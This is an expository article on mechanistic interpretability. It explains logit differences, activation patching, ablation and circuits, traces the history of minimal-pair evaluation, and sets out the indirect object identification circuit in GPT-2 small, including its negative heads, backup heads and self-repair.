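# Defining a language model's behaviour as a task: prompts, single-token answers and the logit difference

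## Tokens, logits and the logit difference

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by studying its internal parts. Researchers in this field who work on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually try to explain one narrow behaviour at a time, such as ending a sentence with the right name. They write a set of prompts that trigger the behaviour, decide in advance which word counts as correct, and measure the result of every experiment with a single number. A behaviour defined this way for testing is called a task. The number is often the logit difference, which measures how much higher the model scores the correct word than one particular wrong word.

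### From text to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. To produce text, a program picks one token using these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. An answer of several tokens therefore takes several runs. When the prompt asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*, one run yields "Charles" and the next yields "Darwin".

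A model can be tested without generating any text. Jurafsky and Martin classify sentiment by comparing two tokens. They end a prompt with "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and check whether "positive" or "negative" has the higher probability as the next token. The test needs only one run of the model and one position in the text, which makes it convenient for studying what happens inside the model.

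The probabilities come from an earlier set of numbers. For each token the model first computes a logit, a raw score that can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. Writing z(a) for the logit of token a, and Z for the sum of exp(z) over the whole vocabulary:

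p(a) = exp(z(a)) / Z

Much of the literature uses the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary". It comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that the vocabulary holds only three tokens and the model gives them these logits:

| Token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
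|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 5 | 148.4 | 0.71 |
| the | 4 | 54.6 | 0.26 |
| John | 2 | 7.4 | 0.04 |

The exponentials add up to 210.4, and dividing each by that total gives the last column (which sums to slightly more than 1 because of rounding). The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 5 − 2 = 3, so "Mary" is *e*³, or about 20, times as probable as "John".

The match holds for any two tokens in any vocabulary. Taking the natural logarithm of the softmax formula for tokens a and b gives

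ln p(a) = z(a) − ln Z

ln p(b) = z(b) − ln Z

Both lines contain the same ln Z, because the two tokens share one denominator. Subtracting the second line from the first removes it:

z(a) − z(b) = ln p(a) − ln p(b) = ln( p(a) / p(b) )

So the logit difference is the logarithm of the odds between the two tokens. At zero the tokens are equally likely, each further unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and a negative value means the wrong answer is more likely. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) states this identity as a corollary, along with a lemma that adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Logits of 105, 104 and 102 would give the same probabilities as the table above, so the 5 next to "Mary" has meaning only relative to the other logits, as in the gap of 3.

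The third token's logit cancels out of the result. *Distillation as Probability Transport* (2026) uses the same cancellation to prove that the log-ratio of two tokens depends directly only on their own logits. If the logit of "the" rises from 4 to 6 in the example, the probability of "Mary" falls from 0.71 to 0.27, and "the" becomes the most likely next token at 0.72. The odds between "Mary" and "John" are still 20 to 1, and the logit difference is still 3. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers seriously examined whether a metric should behave this way.

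### The residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer usually contains several attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. An attention head moves information from one token's position to another's. On the prompt above, for example, a head could carry information about "Mary" to the final word, "to", where the model makes its prediction. An MLP layer transforms the information at each position separately.

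*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer as a set of parts around a shared running sum, the residual stream. At every position, the sum starts as the token's embedding. Each head or MLP layer takes the current sum as input and adds its output back in. The residual stream does no processing of its own, so at any depth it equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. What one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative.

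After the last layer the model rescales the sum (a step with the name layer norm) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The logit of "Mary" is the dot product of the final sum with the list for "Mary". With x for the rescaled sum at the last position and u for the lists in the unembedding matrix, the logit difference is

z(Mary) − z(John) = x · (u(Mary) − u(John))

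The logit difference measures how far the final sum points in one fixed direction. Because each part of the model adds its own contribution to that sum, each part raises or lowers the logit difference by some amount, although layer norm complicates this by rescaling all the contributions together.

A component is any part of the model that a researcher can intervene on separately. Researchers usually choose attention heads and MLP layers. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model in which Wang and colleagues studied the Mary and John sentence, has 144 attention heads (12 in each of its 12 layers) and 12 MLP layers. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) count between 234 and 1,188 such components in five newer models with two to four billion parameters. They also divide the MLP layers of these models into individual neurons, which gives between 229,376 and 350,208 units.

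### The definition of a task

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, formally define a task as a pair, τ = (D, s). D is a dataset of inputs, each with its answer. The score s takes the model's logits on an input, together with the answer, and returns a number that is higher when the model does better. Many other works call s a metric. For the Mary and John sentence, D would hold many sentences of the same form with different names and places, and s could be the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. The model's result on the task is the average of s over D.

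The definition doesn't require a single right token or a logit difference. Shi and colleagues give the example of a task in which the model reads "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" and has to supply two more digits. Any number above 73 makes sense, so the score compares the total probability of the numbers above 73 with the total probability of the rest.

The definition has changed little since. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a task as a distribution of inputs that elicits the behaviour, plus a metric that maps the next-token logits to a single number, and gives the logit difference as an example. Li and Subramani pair each original prompt, called the clean prompt, and its answer with a corrupted prompt, a near copy with a small change that makes a different answer correct. Researchers need only the clean prompt to measure a model's result on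 a task, but they also need the corrupted prompt to find which components produced that result.

### Activation patching

An activation is the output that a component computes on a particular run of the model. In activation patching, a researcher replaces a component's activation in one run with the activation the same component had on another prompt, lets the rest of the run proceed as normal, and observes what happens to the score. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out the procedure as three runs, with "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the clean prompt and "The Colosseum is in" as the corrupted one:

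1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", for which the answer is "Paris". The researcher saves the activations of the components under study.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in", for which the answer is "Rome". The researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in" again, but the researcher overwrites the activation of one component with its saved value from the clean run.

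If the patched run moves towards "Paris", the component carried information that separates the two prompts. Zhang and Nanda express the size of the move, when the metric is the logit difference (LD) between "Paris" and "Rome", as a share of the whole distance between the clean and corrupted runs:

(LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run, and patching one MLP layer raises it from −4 to 2. The patch has restored 6 of the 8 units between the two runs, which gives a value of 0.75. A value of 0 would mean the patch had no effect, and 1 would mean it restored the full clean score. The researcher repeats the patched run for each component until every head or MLP layer has a value.

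The values reflect only what differs between the prompts. Both sentences above are in English and ask for the location of a landmark, so a component that responds to those facts has a similar activation in both runs, and swapping one activation for the other has little effect.

In a small experiment in *Attribution Patching*, Nanda patched the whole residual stream of GPT-2 small, one layer and one position at a time. The clean prompt was "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". In the corrupted prompt Mary gave the bag, so the right answer changed from "Mary" to "John". In the early layers, only patches at the second mention of the giver's name restored the clean answer. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the last word of the prompt, where it stayed through the final layer. The experiment traced the giver's identity through the model but, as Nanda points out,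 did not show what the model computes from it.

Researchers also patch in the other direction, running the model on the clean prompt, inserting activations from the corrupted prompt, and looking for the patches that spoil the correct answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call it denoising to put clean activations into the corrupted run, and noising to do the reverse. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether the activation is necessary to maintain it.

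Noising and denoising often identify different components. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present there. The corrupted prompts consist of random words. Noising the head, the neuron or the embedding of either word breaks the completion, so noising finds every part. Denoising the head alone does not restore "Prize", because the neuron still lacks "Peace". Only denoising the neuron's output is enough, so denoising finds that component and misses the others.

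The pattern reverses when either of two components can produce the answer alone. Noising one of them leaves the answer intact because the other still produces it, while denoising either one restores the answer.

### Ablation and circuits

Ablation replaces a component's activation to remove the information it carries, and the researcher measures how much the score changes. The replacement can be zero, the component's average activation or its activation on another input, and the choice can change the results. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for this research, offers these three options.

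Patching and ablation give scores to components. To turn these scores into an explanation, researchers treat the model as a graph. The components are its nodes, and an edge runs from one component to a later one whose input includes the first one's output. Because all components add to the same residual stream, a head in layer 2 has edges to components in layer 11 as well as layer 3. A circuit is a subgraph, a selection of these components and connections, that is responsible for some behaviour. For instance, Wang and colleagues' circuit for the Mary and John sentence contains 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small.

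A circuit is only a list of heads and edges, so researchers run it by keeping the whole model, ablating everything outside the circuit and reading the logits as usual. The circuit's faithfulness is how closely its score on a task matches the full model's. Shi and colleagues give one version of this measure, the absolute difference between the two scores on each input, averaged over the dataset, so a smaller value means a more faithful circuit. If the full model has a logit difference of 3 on every prompt and the circuit has 2.7, the value is 0.3.

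In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) include this test in their definition of a circuit as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on the target task. They intend the definition to depend on the method, so the circuit a researcher finds varies with how the researcher draws the graph, selects the edges and measures faithfulness.

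## Why researchers study one behaviour at a time, 2016 to 2022

The practice of testing a language model on one narrow behaviour comes from linguistics. Linguists learn what speakers know about their language by asking them to judge minimal pairs, which are nearly identical sentences where only one is grammatical, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". From 2016, researchers tested language models on pairs like this, and by 2020 they were using the same kind of contrast to measure the effect of changing a model's internal activations.

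### Minimal pairs

The usual score for a language model at the time was perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts the words of ordinary, unseen text. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, objected that common phrases, meaning and grammar can all help a model predict words, and perplexity does not separate them. Most sentences are grammatically simple, so a model can score well on average while failing on the hard ones.

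In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) isolated one piece of grammar, the agreement between a subject and its verb. After "The keys to the cabinet", the verb should be "are", because the subject is "keys". A model that matches the verb to the nearest noun would choose "is". Linzen and colleagues call a noun like "cabinet" an attractor, meaning that it stands between the subject and verb and differs from the subject in number.

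Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) collected about 1.35 million training and test problems from Wikipedia and gave them to LSTMs, a type of network that reads a sentence one word at a time and was common before transformers. An LSTM trained directly to guess whether the verb was singular or plural was wrong 0.83% of the time. They trained another LSTM only to predict the next word, and counted it as correct if it gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. It was wrong 6.78% of the time.

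Both error rates look low because most of the problems are easy. A network given only the common nouns before the verb had an error rate of just 4.2%. On sentences with several attractors, the next-word LSTM did worse than chance. A far larger language model from Google had an error rate of 28.5% on sentences with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that an LSTM could not learn this rule from next-word prediction alone. But according to the review *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020), Gulordava and colleagues found in 2018 that LSTMs trained only to predict the next word matched verbs to their subjects with high accuracy in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian.

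Sentences with attractors are rare in ordinary text, and natural sentences contain other clues to the right verb. Marvin and Linzen therefore wrote sentence templates and filled them in automatically to make about 350,000 pairs, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. A model passed a pair if it gave the whole grammatical sentence the higher probability, so random guessing would score 50%. The table shows some of the results, including those of a 5-gram model, which predicts words from counts of short word sequences.

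| Type of pair | Example | 5-gram | LSTM | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | The author laughs / laugh | 79% | 94% | 96% |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The farmer near the parents smiles / smile | 50% | 57% | 85% |
| Across an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents love swims / swim | 50% | 50% | 85% |
| Inside an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents love / loves swims | 50% | 84% | 78% |
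| Negative polarity | No / Most students have ever lived here | 6% | 40% | 98% |

The sentence pairs in the last row are badly matched. If the sentences in each pair differed only in grammar, the 5-gram model should have scored near 50%, but it scored 6%, probably because "most students" is a more common phrase than "no students". Marvin and Linzen acknowledged that this made the results on these pairs harder to interpret.

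Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, criticised earlier studies for each using its own metrics and covering only a few constructions, which limited conclusions about a model's overall grammar. Their benchmark has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, grouped into 12 areas of English grammar. A version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters chose the grammatical sentence in 81.5% of pairs, against 88.6% for individual human judges. It came close to the humans on subject-verb agreement, with 89.0% against 90.9%, but did much worse on island effects, with 70.6% against 84.9%. Island effects are the rules that allow "Which bikes is John fixing?" but forbid "Which is John fixing bikes?"

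Warstadt and colleagues also compared two ways of scoring a pair of sentences. The first compares the probabilities of the whole sentences, including any words after the grammatical error. A model might therefore give "The cats are numerous" a higher probability than "The cats is numerous" only because "are numerous" is a common phrase. The second compares the probabilities of "are" and "is" straight after "The cats". This avoids the problem but works only when the earlier words determine the right answer. The two methods gave similar accuracies overall but differed on some constructions.

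*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises the templates for often producing implausible sentences with little variety of structure. Warstadt and colleagues had argued that a sentence like "Sam ran around some glaciers" is odd, but the other sentence in its pair is equally odd, so the difference in probability still comes from the grammar. This argument addresses the implausibility but not the lack of variety.

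### From testing outputs to changing activations

A minimal pair shows whether a model gets the grammar right, but not how. In an early attempt to look inside a network, Linzen and colleagues gave theirs 80 constructed phrases, such as "The toys of the boy" and "The toys that the boy", and plotted the activity of its 50 internal units. The next verb has to agree with "toys" in the first phrase and with "boy" in the second. One unit tracked whether the first noun was singular or plural throughout the "of" phrases, but in the other phrases it reset at "that" and then tracked the second noun.

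Observing a unit's activity does not establish that the network uses it. Probing, in which researchers train a separate classifier to read a property such as grammatical number from a model's activations, has the same problem. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the information could be present by coincidence. They instead changed the activations and measured the effect on the output.

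Vig and colleagues took their method, mediation analysis, from statistics. In a standard example, a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects their health. Mediation analysis separates the part of the drug's effect that passes through the aspirin from the rest. Vig and colleagues treated a change to the prompt as the drug and a component of the model as the aspirin.

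They studied gender bias with prompts such as "The nurse said that". In their worked example, the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. They defined the total effect of the replacement as

13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

To measure one component's share of the effect, the researchers used activation patching. They inserted the component's activation from the "man" run into the "nurse" run and recorded how much the ratio changed. Switching the whole prompt from "nurse" to "man" raises the logit difference between "he" and "she" from about −2.0 to 2.6.

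Vig and colleagues combined 17 templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts, leaving out any profession that GPT-2 splits into several tokens. To study the attention heads, they used longer prompts from other datasets, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". In GPT-2 small, changing 10 of the 144 heads together had as large an effect as changing all of them.

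On the profession prompts, changing about 4% of the neurons was enough to match the effect of changing them all. But when Vig and colleagues changed each neuron separately and added up the effects, the sum was only 4.0, compared with 112.3 for changing all the neurons at once. The neurons' separate effects therefore predicted their combined effect poorly.

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) returned to subject-verb agreement with this method in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*. They wrote 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures. In some structures the verb directly follows its subject, as in "The athlete confuses", while in others words come between them, as in "The kids gently admire" or "The mother behind the cars approves". They changed the prompts by switching the subject between singular and plural, and their score was the probability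 of the wrong verb form divided by that of the right form.

This ratio measures the size of the gap between the two verb forms, which accuracy does not. The distinction mattered because larger models chose the right form more often but did not always show a larger gap.

Finlayson and colleagues then measured the effect of individual neurons and averaged the strongest 5% in each layer. When subject and verb were adjacent, the effects in GPT-2 grew towards the final layers. When anything came between them, even a single adverb, the effects peaked at the bottom of the model and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero. They interpreted the two patterns as two mechanisms for one grammatical rule. Transformer-XL had the same two patterns, but XLNet, which learns from many reorderings of each sentence, had only one. These results are averages over many neurons, so they suggest separate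 mechanisms but don't show what either one computes.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied facts rather than grammar. They chose 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, already answered correctly. For example, the model should complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They measured only the probability of the correct answer and did not compare it with that of a chosen wrong answer.

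*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) used noise instead of a second, matched prompt. It added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, such as "The Space Needle", which lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%. It then restored one activation at a time to its original value. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token, around layer 15 of 48, raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of what the noise had removed. Restoring the outputs of several neighbouring MLP layers together at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while doing the same for attention layers recovered only 1.6.

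From these measurements, Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall facts about a subject while the model processes the end of the subject's name. Zhang and Nanda later repeated the measurements with other metrics. Meng and colleagues tested the idea by rewriting the weights of a single MLP layer, for example to make the model place the Space Needle in Paris. On a test of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary retraining of one layer reached 99.6%, so the 99.8% result alone is weak evidence about where the model stores its facts.

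### The argument for a narrow task

All of these experiments required researchers to choose a score first. Patching one attention head can change the logit of every token in the vocabulary, usually by a small amount, and researchers cannot tell from these changes alone whether the head matters or for what. Once they choose to measure "he" against "she", each patch gives a number, and they can rank hundreds of heads or thousands of neurons by their effect. A tutorial for TransformerLens, a software library for such experiments, therefore begins the study of a circuit by choosing the capability to explain.

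The score has to be narrow because a model does many things at once on any prompt. To continue "The nurse said that", it has to detect that the text is English, that a new clause is starting and that a pronoun would fit, and predict which pronoun is likely. Replacing "nurse" with "man" holds most of this fixed, as with the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. How well this control works depends on how closely the prompts match, as the "no students" and "most students" pairs showed.

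A narrow behaviour can also suggest a short algorithm to look for, whereas nobody has one for continuing a news article. For subject-verb agreement, the model might copy the number of the nearest noun, or it might find the grammatical subject and copy its number. Both rules give "are" after "The keys", but after "The keys to the cabinet" the first gives "is" and the second gives "are", so a researcher can use prompts like this to tell them apart. Wang and colleagues chose the Mary and John sentence partly because it suggests a short rule, which is to predict the name that isn't the subject of the last clause. They could then search for heads that carry out the steps of that rule.

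Later researchers have had more practical reasons to reuse an established task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reuses the Mary and John sentence because the answer is a single token, the template allows controlled changes to names and places, and the model succeeds on some prompts and fails on others. Its results can also be compared with earlier work.

### Model organisms

Wang and colleagues defended their narrow focus by comparing it to the use of model organisms in biology. Biologists study a few species closely, such as the fruit fly, and learn things that hold for many others. Wang and colleagues expected the same from a detailed study of one task in one model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that a shared object of study lets researchers check each other's results and build tools on a reliable foundation, but notes that the field has not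 agreed on which network to use.

Results on a few chosen behaviours may not generalise to the rest of the model, and researchers who did this work raised versions of this objection themselves. Linzen and colleagues left it to future experiments to test whether their findings would extend to other constructions and languages. Finlayson and colleagues warned against extrapolating from English agreement to other tasks. They also worried that their method is easiest to apply when there are exactly two possible answers, and that popularising it could make work on less clear-cut problems harder.

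The way researchers choose tasks strengthens the objection. Behaviours picked because they have short, understandable rules are not a random sample of what a language model does, so success in explaining them could reflect the choice of task as much as the nature of the model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* raises the related concern that work confined to model organisms may produce true statements about networks without immediate practical benefit.

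Wang and colleagues replied that detailed cases reveal structures that turn up elsewhere. By 2022, work on different models gave this some support. Vig and colleagues found that a small share of the heads carried most of the gender effect in every size of GPT-2 they tried, and also in Transformer-XL and XLNet. Their results were mixed for models such as BERT, which predict missing words instead of the next word. Meng and colleagues saw similar patterns for facts in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, which have 6 and 20 billion parameters.

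There was less evidence that structures inside models recur across different tasks. Finlayson and colleagues found that sentence structures that linguists would consider similar tended to share more of their important neurons, but all of these sentence structures tested the same agreement rule. Five years later, *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) still reports that causal methods have rarely been used to study the sharing of individual attention heads between constructions.

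The best example available to Wang and colleagues was the induction head, a type of attention head that Elhage and colleagues had described in 2021. When a token appears for a second time, an induction head attends to the token that followed it the first time and raises the probability of the same token coming next. Wang and colleagues found that induction heads were also active on the Mary and John sentence, but in this new task the heads had a different function, which was to help signal that a name had appeared before and where.

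## Indirect object identification: one task specified in full, 2022

Wang and colleagues called the behaviour in the Mary and John sentence "indirect object identification" (IOI). In "John gave a drink to Mary", John is the subject and Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink. An IOI prompt introduces two people, mentions one of them again as the giver, and stops just before the receiver's name. The right answer is the name that appears only once.

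### The prompts

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, such as "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to" and "While [B] and [A] were working at the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to". In two of the 15, B speaks to A after an argument instead of giving anything. They drew the names at random from 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common words. They used every template with the first two names swapped as well, so B comes first in some prompts and second in others.

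Every name, place and object is a single token, so all prompts from one template have the same length and the giver's second mention is always at the same position. A researcher can therefore average a head's activation at that position over many prompts.

Random names also remove a bias from the average. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial that repeats part of the study, notes that a fixed term near the end of GPT-2 small raises the logit of "John" by 1 relative to "Mary" on every prompt. This bias cancels out if each name is the right answer equally often.

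A second set of prompts uses the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Tom and Anna went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". No name appears twice, so the sentence has no single right answer. Wang and colleagues called this set the ABC distribution and took the replacement activations for their patching experiments from it. In their ablations, they replaced a head's activation with its average over ABC prompts from the same template.

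Averages over the IOI prompts would have removed too little information. A name appears twice in every IOI prompt, so if a head signals that a name is repeated, the average contains that signal too, and the ablated model could still use it. The ABC average lacks the signal but keeps the grammar of the template.

### How well GPT-2 small does the task

Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 between the right name and the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit on 99.3% of the prompts, but its mean probability was only 49%.

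These figures are compatible because only the probability depends on the rest of the vocabulary. A logit difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. On a prompt where the right name has a probability of 49%, the wrong name would have about 1.4%, and the other half of the probability would go to other tokens. The tutorial shows some of them for a prompt in which John gives Mary a bottle of milk:

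| Token | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Mary | 18.09 | 70.1% |
| the | 15.38 | 4.7% |
| John | 15.35 | 4.5% |
| them | 15.25 | 4.1% |
| his | 14.84 | 2.7% |

The logit difference here is 18.09 − 15.35 = 2.74, and it would stay at 2.74 even if the logit of "the" rose above that of "Mary". Preferring the right name to the wrong one is therefore a weaker test than ranking it first, which requires it to beat all of the roughly 50,000 other tokens.

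*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) measured the gap between the two tests using three templates with larger lists of names, places and objects. GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one on about 99% of these prompts and first among all tokens on about 91%. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, found a much larger gap in OLMoE, an open model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters on each token. OLMoE ranked the right name above the wrong one on 99.6% of prompts but first among all tokens on only 58.6%, because tokens such as function words and punctuation often ranked above both names.

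Averages also hide large differences between prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* counted GPT-2 small as correct only if the first word it produced was the right name, and found an accuracy of 79.7% on 300 prompts. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. Across five random sets of prompts, the failure rate for "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93%. This scoring counts both "the" and the wrong name, "John", as failures, so it does not show whether the model no longer preferred the right name to the wrong one or was predicting something other than a name.

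### Tracing the circuit back from the logits

Wang and colleagues started from an algorithm that would be enough to solve the task:

1. Identify all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that appears more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

They then searched for heads that carry out these steps, starting at the output because the logit difference gives a direct measure there. Ordinary activation patching would not have been precise enough, because patching one head also makes later heads change their output. The score therefore mixes the head's direct effect on the logits with effects that pass through other heads.

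They solved this with path patching. They ran the model on an IOI prompt, replaced one head's output with its output on the matching ABC prompt, and froze all the other heads at their original outputs. The patched head could then change the logits only through the residual stream and the MLP layers. They repeated this for each head and measured the average change in the logit difference.

Only a few heads, all in the last three layers, had a large direct effect. A head's label gives its layer and its number within that layer, both counted from zero. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it.

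The three heads that lowered the logit difference when patched attend mostly to the indirect object, with an average attention of 0.59 out of 1. To test whether these heads copy whatever name they attend to, Wang and colleagues calculated from the weights what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five tokens with the highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these heads name movers.

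The next step was to explain why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". A head computes a query at its current position and a key at every earlier position, and attends most where the query and key match best. Wang and colleagues again used path patching, now on paths from earlier heads to the name movers' queries, and found four heads whose removal from those paths lowered the logit difference. Patching all four together made the name movers attend more to the subject's first mention. They named these four heads "S-inhibition heads", where S stands for subject.

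The outputs of the S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from a particular name or a particular position. To separate these signals, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from altered prompts. For example, swapping the first two names while keeping the giver the same inverts the position signal but leaves the name signal unchanged. The table gives the resulting logit differences.

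| Name signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Inverting the position signal alone was enough to make the model prefer the wrong name. With each signal coded as 1 for original and −1 for inverted, and the name signal as 0 for random, a simple sum fits the six results closely:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

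The position signal seems to be the distance between the subject's two mentions. When the altered prompts had longer openings but the same distance between the mentions, patching barely changed the logit difference, from 3.56 to 3.57.

Wang and colleagues then traced back one more step, to heads that act at the subject's second mention. Duplicate token heads attend to the first mention, and induction heads attend to the word right after it. Patching these heads to alter the position signal lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect. They did not have time for some further checks, such as whether the duplicate token heads' weights really detect repeated tokens.

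The full circuit contains 26 heads, each active at particular positions, and these make up 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position:

| Class | Heads | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | Attend from the subject's second mention to its first |
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about each token to the next position |
| Induction | 4 | Use that information to locate the subject's first mention |
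| S-inhibition | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from the subject |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to a name and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Raise the right name's logit after the name movers are removed |

In the abstract on the website of ICLR, the conference that accepted their study, Wang and colleagues count 28 heads, but the number of classes is unchanged.

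### Negative heads

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 reduce the model's score on the task. They attend to names as the name movers do, but lower the logit of the name they attend to. Path patching separated them clearly from the helpful heads because the logit difference has a sign, whereas a score based on probability can miss them. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads hedge the model's predictions to avoid a high penalty in training when the model is confident and wrong.

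In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied what head 10.7 does outside the task, on ordinary web text. They found that when earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that token and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, it lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war". When they removed everything else the head does, 76.9% of its effect on the model's output remained.

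This explains why head 10.7 suppresses "Mary" on IOI prompts, where the name movers predict that name and it already appears in the text. The suppression lowers the score on this task but reduces the model's prediction error across ordinary text. Researchers found the head by studying this narrow task, which gave a misleading impression of the head's purpose.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reproduced the circuit in GPT-2 medium, which is about three times as large as GPT-2 small, and found one active negative head. That head appeared to lower the subject's logit, which would help with the task.

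### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail without them. They ran path patching again on the ablated model and found that other heads now affected the logits directly. Even head 10.7 changed from lowering the logit difference to raising it.

They selected eight of these heads, using a somewhat arbitrary threshold of a 2% effect, and called them backup name movers. In the intact model, four of the eight behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names, and the other two favour the subject.

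*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) later found that removing the name movers reduced the logit difference, originally 2.57, by 0.28, or about 11%. Removing the backup heads as well caused 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects. An ordinary ablation study can underestimate both groups because it tests one head at a time. Other heads compensate for a missing name mover, and removing a backup head has little effect while the name movers are still there.

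Gong and colleagues therefore measured how much each head's ablation effect grows once the name movers are removed. When they ranked heads by this growth, a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time. The figure was 67% for the best method they tried that uses only the intact model.

Researchers call this compensation self-repair, and its cause is still in dispute. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might make the network robust to damage. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in models trained without dropout. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it in several model families on general text. In their experiments, the repair was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, and it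 sometimes more than made up for the original effect.

The two negative heads cause part of the self-repair on IOI prompts. They suppress predicted tokens, so they have less to suppress and do less harm once the name movers stop predicting "Mary". McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the self-repair to these heads and found that the backup heads work by a different mechanism.

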